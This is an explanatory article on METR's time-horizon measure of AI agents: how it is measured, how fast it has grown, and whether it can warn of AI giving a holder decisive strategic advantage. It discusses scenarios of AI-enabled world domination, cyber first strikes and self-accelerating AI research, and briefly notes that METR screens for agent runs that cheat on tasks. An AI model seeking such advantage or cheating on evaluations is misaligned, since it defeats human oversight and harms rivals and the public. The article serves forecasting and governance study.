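# AI task-horizon trends as an early warning of decisive AI capability

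## What would an early warning of decisive AI capability have to show?

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act on a computer by running commands, editing files, reading the results and choosing its next step. Its time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however fast the agent itself works.

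METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the task-horizon measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the task horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Some analysts now watch this trend for early warning of AI so capable that the company or state holding it could defeat any rival. Others doubt that AI will ever give anyone that kind of advantage.

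Strategists want the warning early because the preparations are slow, and a government that began them on the day of a surprise would finish far too late. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre pointed out that governments do not build this technology and said they should have plans ready for surprises, including one in which China gets ahead. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to US officials the same month, listed some of what such plans would involve, including formal standards for testing dangerous capabilities and security strong enough to stop a hostile state from copying a model. The strongest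 security might need hardware that does not exist yet.

### Decisive capability and general-purpose technology

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2017). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is more specific, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. For a warning, how long rivals have to react matters more than the extent of the conquest. Decisive capability is AI capability that would let its holder overcome rivals before they could respond.

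This is a demanding condition between nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, notes that the leader's AI would have to undermine a rival's power to threaten nuclear retaliation. Much of that threat comes from submarines that nobody can find. An OpenAI paper on international security gives the example of AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Navies would then have capabilities by 2040 that they would otherwise have expected only long afterwards. Mitre's example, which needs less hardware, is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it makes a "splendid first cyber strike" possible.

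Whether an AI advance is decisive depends heavily on its speed, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He considered a team with a billion-dollar budget and noted that even if it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He allowed one realistic exception, an abrupt change in which kinds of resources matter. If AI research went quickly from a small part of the world economy to the largest part, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. A slow change of the same size would not matter much, because others would adjust. Christiano thought the fast version was fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

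On the rival view, AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, becomes powerful by spreading slowly through many uses. *The Manhattan Trap* observes that if AI diffuses as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, applies similar reasoning to a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, distinguishes three camps: sprinters expect AGI and profound disruption soon, marathoners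 expect AI to spread selectively from sector to sector, and skeptics liken AI to the dot-com bubble.

The views can overlap. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage" that builds gradually, as deployment and reinvestment widen an early lead until followers can no longer catch up.

What makes a warning useful depends on which view one holds. People who expect a decisive jump want to know when it will come, so they look at the capability of the best models, while those who expect slow spread can learn more from adoption, such as how many firms and ministries have reorganised their work around AI. Whether the horizon trend can date a jump is a separate question from whether it can help to show which view is correct.

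### Leading indicators, false alarms and misses

A leading indicator is a measurement that reliably changes before the event it is used to predict. For example, positive COVID-19 tests rise before hospital admissions do, because people often test positive within days of infection and those who become seriously ill tend to reach hospital about a week later. Whether that week is useful depends on how long the hospital takes to respond. It is enough time to clear a ward if that takes four days, but not to recruit nurses if that takes a month, however accurate the case count is.

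The case count can also fail as a warning in two ways. In a false alarm, cases climb but admissions don't, perhaps because the city opened more testing sites or because a milder variant is spreading. In a miss, the wards fill without an earlier rise in recorded cases, as can happen when an outbreak runs through care homes where nobody is testing. A manager who acts on every 10% rise will catch more waves than one who waits for cases to double, but will also cancel more operations unnecessarily. Where to set the trigger depends on how much harm each error does.

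Epidemiologists can check a warning rule against many past waves, but decisive AI capability has no past cases, so nobody can count how often the horizon trend gave a false alarm or missed a real event. Also, if surprise is part of what makes an advantage decisive, as Christiano argued, a warning that people act on may prevent the event and later look like a false alarm. The case for the trend therefore has to rest on a chain of reasons for thinking that longer horizons lead to decisive capability.

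### The chain of claims

To treat the horizon trend as an early warning of decisive capability is to accept five claims:

1. The time horizon tracks a real ability of AI agents.
2. That ability extends to the work that matters for power.
3. Growth in the ability leads to a jump, meaning a large rise in capability over a short time.
4. The jump would be decisive for whoever made it.
5. People who can act on the change would see it in time.

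The claim about real ability is needed because a time horizon is an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast it with the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which plots a physical quantity. METR gives a fixed collection of tasks, the task suite, to both people and agents, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success on each task to how long the task takes people. The result is informative to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. It also has to reflect general skill at such tasks, because if developers trained their models on close copies of the test, the measured time horizon would rise without a matching rise in ability.

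METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The work that decides a contest between states includes AI research and cyber operations, which resemble those tasks, but also weapons development, intelligence analysis and the running of large organisations. Kwa and colleagues give one reason to expect ability on METR's tasks to carry over to this other work. AI performance in different areas has risen together in the past, so a system with a very long horizon on software may be capable in general.

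Even exponential growth is not yet a jump. The usual mechanism for a jump is the automation of AI research. METR told the US government that AI systems are getting better at the very research that produces better AI systems, "in a feedback loop that could be very destabilizing". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that in some economic models the loop compresses many years of progress into months. Smooth growth in ability might also produce a jump in military effect, if ability has to pass some level before it is useful. The OpenAI paper lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI that matter most for security.

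Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They could not rule out that a system with that horizon, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm. They chose a month for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge of a job as a person does.

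Whether a jump in AI capability would be decisive depends on rivals as well as on the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the claim that it would be. The fullest come from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the military advantage would prevail even against nuclear deterrents. For the claim to be right, the leader must turn the new capability into usable power before a competitor builds, buys or steals something equivalent.

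For people to see the change in time, it has to show in the measurements, the measurements have to reach someone with the authority to respond, and enough time has to remain for the response. METR publishes horizons for models that are already public, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. CNAS raises the possibility that the emergence of AGI will be neither discrete nor observable. The amount of warning also depends on how fast horizons grow. Going from a horizon of ten hours to one of 167 hours takes about four doublings, which is 28 months if each doubling takes seven months and 16 months if each takes four. A lasting change in the growth rate would therefore change the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours, and it might also be a sign of a jump.

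All five claims must be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A rising trend is a false alarm if horizons grow but the skill does not transfer, or if it transfers without any jump. A jump would be missed if the task suite did not register it, for instance because the breakthrough came in a kind of work that the suite leaves out. Less ambitious uses of the trend depend on fewer of these claims. An employer deciding which programming tasks to hand over next year can ignore the claims about jumps and rivals.

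### Why analysts turned to this trend

Task horizons are appealing partly because they measure capability in human time. Most people have a sense of what a colleague can do in an afternoon, but a benchmark score of 70% means little to anyone who has not studied the questions. Nguyen and Fithian call anchoring capability to an outside scale the chart's key idea. The main alternative they name, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score without converting it into human time. It draws on more evidence but is harder to interpret.

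The task-horizon record is also unusually long. Most benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that models solve so much of the test that it no longer separates the stronger from the weaker. This makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Kwa and colleagues could place both GPT-2 (2019) and OpenAI's o3 (2025) on the horizon scale, at two seconds and 110 minutes respectively.

Between those points the growth was regular enough to plot as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which makes it easy to extend into a forecast. The regularity also limits how much some errors affect that forecast. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the slope would stay the same and the forecast date would move by a little over three doublings, or just under two years at the seven-month rate. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), considers the slope and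 the projected date of a one-month horizon the most important numbers, ahead of the figure for any single model. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also advises policymakers to watch the slope.

Forecasters have gone furthest in using the trend as a warning. According to *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, which criticizes the confidence people place in the trend, it was the main input to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, cited METR's revised measurements as one reason it changed its forecasts in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR itself asked the US government in 2025 to plan around the growth in horizons. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart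 with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Investors follow the chart too, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) called it only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes this influence as a worrying sign of how easily flawed research can win over experts.

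Jacob Steinhardt, in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, groups METR's horizons with carbon dioxide monitoring and COVID-19 testing as measurements policymakers can use to see how fast a problem is growing. He adds that carbon dioxide was a natural thing to monitor because scientists already understood how emissions lead to warming, while it is less obvious what to measure for AI.

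## How is a time horizon measured?

METR rates an agent by testing it on tasks of known difficulty, measured by how long skilled people need to complete each one.

### Tasks and human times

METR's original suite had 170 tasks that a program could score, and Nguyen and Fithian count 228 in the current version, sorted into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. One of the longest, an 8-hour task, is to write graphics processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

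A task also has to be one connected piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

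To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR records their screens and pays bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. For their first paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

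About four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the agents' results better. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead, so those times are less certain.

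METR handled two groups of tasks differently. In seven machine-learning research tasks, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts each as an eight-hour task. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For tasks that take only seconds, METR's own staff answered in a web app built for the purpose, because the usual set-up would have taken longer than the tasks themselves.

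### From runs to a curve

A model needs a scaffold, the software that turns it into an agent. METR tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR limits the time and the amount of text the model can process. It uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find runs in which the agent cheated, and the reviewers correct those scores.

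Each run then counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a sliding score, the pass mark is usually the target that METR gave to the people it timed. METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails, using the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time of a task and S(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success. The fitting procedure finds two numbers for each agent, h and b. The number h is the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, and S(t) is one half whatever the value of b. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^b, whether the doubling is from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10.

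METR also weights tasks so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the result. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

METR estimates each agent's time horizon without using its release date, and adds the date only when it plots the horizons on a chart. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential growth on the chart is therefore an empirical finding, not an assumption of the statistical model.

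### A worked example

For an agent with h = 10 hours and b = 0.8, a one-hour task gives t/h = 0.1. Since 0.1 to the power 0.8 is about 0.16, the predicted chance of success is 1/1.16, or 86%. A 40-hour task, four times as long as the agent's horizon, gives t/h = 4. Since 4 to the power 0.8 is about 3.03, the predicted chance is 1/4.03, or 25%. The agent's chance of success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer.

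The 80% horizon is the value of t at which S(t) = 0.8. There, (t/h)^0.8 = 0.25, so t/h is about 0.18. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 1.8 hours.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. With b = 1, the 80% horizon would be exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 2.5 hours in this example, and a smaller b would make it shorter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.77 and 1.

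METR emphasizes the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost no mistakes in the tasks or their scoring. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent appears to fail 1% of the time. METR does not report horizons at higher reliability, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

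### What the number does not mean

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would write in stages. An agent could also run unattended for a week without achieving anything, and its horizon could still be only minutes.

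The horizon does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR rejects the idea that AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate any job with an eight-hour day. The human times come from people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who knows the project well may need much less time. Most jobs are also outside the fields that METR tests, and they involve dealing with other people and doing work that no program can score.

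The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is mostly an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task, even within METR's suite, though people read it that way. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task would learn more from trying the agent on similar tasks than from its horizon.

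Comparing a time horizon with a human working day can also mislead. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, they measured a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight hours per task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks early for ones where they expected to earn more.

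### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The fitted curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. A 16-hour task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row, so it is not obvious why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should struggle with it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a human.

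On this account, a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one step means failing the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Ord judged the difference from his prediction to be within the margin of error.

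A constant failure rate implies that agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes. People seemed to be better at it. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his proposal of a constant failure rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. When k = 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around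 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but k changed little from one generation to the next.

The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot far from it. The table compares three curves that all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | Success at 1 hour | Success at 40 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
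| METR's logistic curve, b = 0.8 | 86% | 25% | 1.8 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| Constant failure rate | 93% | 6% | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to settle which is right. In the fits to real models that Ord discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. He concludes that horizons at 99%, a success rate that much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain. The choice of curve matters little for forecasts based on the 50% trend, but it matters for predicting when agents could run a critical operation without supervision.

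Ord's revised view, that the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task, goes further than the data allow. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that a success curve like METR's cannot show whether this is true, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 40 hours on easy ones, and half of all tasks are hard. Its failure rate is constant within each task. Its overall success rate is 50% on four-hour tasks, 44% on eight-hour tasks and 38% on 16-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of four hours would give 50%, 25% and 6%. The mixed curve is flatter because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. An analyst who saw only that curve would think the risk was falling during each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

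Zhao made this point precise with a model in which each task has its own difficulty and the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. In this model, any k of at least b can produce a logistic curve with slope b. For the curve in the worked example, with b = 0.8, a falling risk (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2) all produce exactly the same success rates at every length, given a suitable mix of hard and easy tasks, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The curve can rule out a risk that falls very steeply, but no logistic or Weibull curve can rule out one that rises.

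METR's repeated runs on the same task provide more information about k. In the same example, where half of all runs on ten-hour tasks succeed, the chance that two runs on the same task both succeed is 33% if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. An independent analysis that Zhao cites used the repeated runs in a similar way and found values of k above 1, which would mean that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

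That result also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task comes in only one length. Zhao therefore had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, carry out a chain of simple calculations that was either 24 or 48 steps long, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Chained arithmetic is very different from software engineering, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt the assumption for METR's tasks as well. A more direct test would be to record whether an agent is still on course at fixed points within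 a task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's curve is a variant of item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests. In the standard version, the analyst estimates both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students from who answered which questions correctly. METR replaces the estimated difficulty with the time a task takes a human, so its results are in hours.

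The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps the standard version and applies it to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: on the steeper one, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, and on the shallower one about 35.

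A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores at once. This works because the benchmarks overlap in which models took them. If an old model and a newer one both took one test, and the newer one and the latest model both took a harder test, the program can place all three on the same scale, even though the old and latest models never took the same test. Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models this way, using 1,324 scores. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about a model's capability. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

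Because the index doesn't rely on human completion times, it can cover mathematics, science questions and image tasks as well as programming, without anyone paying professionals to spend thousands of hours on them. When a benchmark becomes too easy for models, Epoch AI can add a harder one without timing anyone. A flaw in any single benchmark also affects the result less.

However, Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the score's absolute value is meaningless and that only comparisons between models count. Results on the underlying benchmarks give some sense of what a score means. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5, which scored 150, solved 87% of a set of mock math competition problems and 25% of the much harder FrontierMath problems. These results are informative to people who know the tests, but they do not indicate what work the model could do.

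The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A system that is superb at cyber attack but weak elsewhere can get a low score, so the index could miss a dangerous ability. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch AI guards against selective publication by running some tests itself.

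The index can be converted back into human time, but only roughly. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 should equal four doublings, a sixteenfold increase, but METR measured their horizons at 18 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, an increase of about seven and a half times.

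The ECI's breadth helps show whether progress is speeding up. But an early warning also needs a threshold for action, and the ECI has no equivalent of a one-month task. An official who wanted to set that threshold in ECI points would have to choose an arbitrary score or convert from human time, which would add error.

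## How fast have time horizons grown?

OpenAI's GPT-2, a leading model of early 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The table shows some of the time horizons in between. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, those for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

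| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
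| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because METR changed its task suite in January 2026, and only the last two rows use the new version, Time Horizon 1.1. That version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to about 12 hours in March after correcting a statistical mistake. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite has few tasks that long. The record also has gaps, since METR does not have the capacity to test every notable model. When it added Mythos Preview, its list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

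These intervals are too wide for two models to establish a growth rate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the horizon rose from 50 minutes to 12 hours, or one doubling every three months. But the doubling time could be anywhere from less than two months to four and a half, depending on where the true figure for Opus 4.6 lies in its interval. Analysts therefore fit a line to the horizons of many models.

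### Doubling times

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of 3.3, four months gives 8, and 3.6 months gives 10. Over three years, those rates multiply the horizon by about 35, 512 and 1,024.

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in March 2025, was about seven months. The Time Horizon 1.1 rates and 95% intervals in the next table come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on how far AI could speed up its own development. The most recent figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

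| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The intervals for the 196-day and 131-day doubling times do not quite overlap, which is fairly good evidence that growth has sped up. The difference between growth before and after 2023 is probably larger than these figures show, because the 196-day average includes the recent models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's data in October and found almost the same recent doubling time, 129 days.

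Whether growth has sped up a second time is less clear. The November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), falls inside the interval for the whole period since 2023, so it could be a more precise estimate of the same pace.

The horizons in the first table show roughly when growth sped up. The horizon doubled about every seven months both from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, it doubled every 3.3 months or faster. The switch to a new task suite accounts for some of this, but most of the acceleration seems to have happened in 2025 and 2026. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time only weakly predicts difficulty for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so jumps across that range need to be interpreted differently. This doesn't affect the recent acceleration, because the leading models had already passed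 that range by early 2025.

The faster pace is also less certain at higher reliability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calculated that the 80% horizon doubled every 6.8 months between February 2019 and November 2025, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. That matches the long-run rate for the 50% horizon, but the two seem to differ for the newest models. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, pointed out that the 80% horizon rose quickly up to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope. Opus 4.6 appeared to be well above the existing trend at 50% but was on it at 80%. One reader cited a METR researcher who suspected that noise had raised the recent 50% figures. Users who need an agent to succeed 80% of the time may therefore have seen less acceleration than the main chart shows.

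The forecast date for a one-month horizon shifts by about a year depending on the assumed doubling time. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, the trend reaches one month in spring 2028 if horizons double every seven months, and in spring 2027 if they double every 3.6 months. Both dates would be earlier if Mythos Preview's true horizon was well above 16 hours.

### The shape of the curve

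METR found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, while linear growth adds the same number of minutes. Hyperbolic growth keeps getting faster until the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

The comparison with the hyperbola matters most for an early warning, since AI that sped up its own development might produce growth of that kind. The simplest hyperbola is

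h(t) = A/(T − t)

where T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite and A is a constant. The horizon doubles whenever the remaining time, T − t, halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A curve of this kind through GPT-2 at two seconds and Mythos Preview at 16 hours would give GPT-4 a horizon of less than five seconds. GPT-4 managed about five minutes, so a single hyperbola cannot describe the whole period.

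METR's test does not rule out hyperbolic growth that began later, or a change from one exponential rate to another. Its data end a month after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and include very little of the fast growth. A fair test of whether growth is now faster than exponential would have to include models released since then, but their time-horizon estimates have the widest confidence intervals.

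METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, but for a weaker reason. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and METR has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. Tiny changes in the data would therefore change the estimate enormously. Growth could still level off, but the data so far don't help predict when.

### Why did the pace increase?

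The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. From late 2024, companies used it at scale to make reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's original suite consists of verifiable tasks, so its results would strongly reflect these gains.

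*METR Time Horizons* argues that growth from scaling up reinforcement learning will slow in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning used only a little computing, a company could increase it many times over with little effect on its total computing use. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computing on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and one unit on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total by 83%, and a third time multiplies the total by about 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole computing budget.

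The post predicts that doubling times will return to about seven months. But two years at the faster pace would leave horizons roughly ten times longer than the old trend implied, and a later slowdown would not undo that gain.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, so the speed-up is not limited to METR's tasks. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split the index by company and found that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and then took the lead. Each company's pace doubled only once, which suggests to nostalgebraist that Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning later. If the two speed-ups had separate causes, one might expect OpenAI to have gained from both and to be improving four times as fast as before.

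METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has a different explanation for the company's acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to AI research was probably responsible for most of the difference. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter from the report. The acceleration should fade if it was a late gain from reinforcement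 learning, but it could grow as the AI improves if it came from AI doing research.

Tests that forbid written reasoning give some support to the reinforcement-learning account. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had models answer questions from 43 benchmarks directly. GPT-5.5 reached 50% on questions that take people about three minutes, and these horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. The ability to reason in writing, which reinforcement learning develops, may therefore account for much of the faster growth in other time horizons. The comparison is loose, though, because answering a question in one go is very different from working through one of METR's software tasks.

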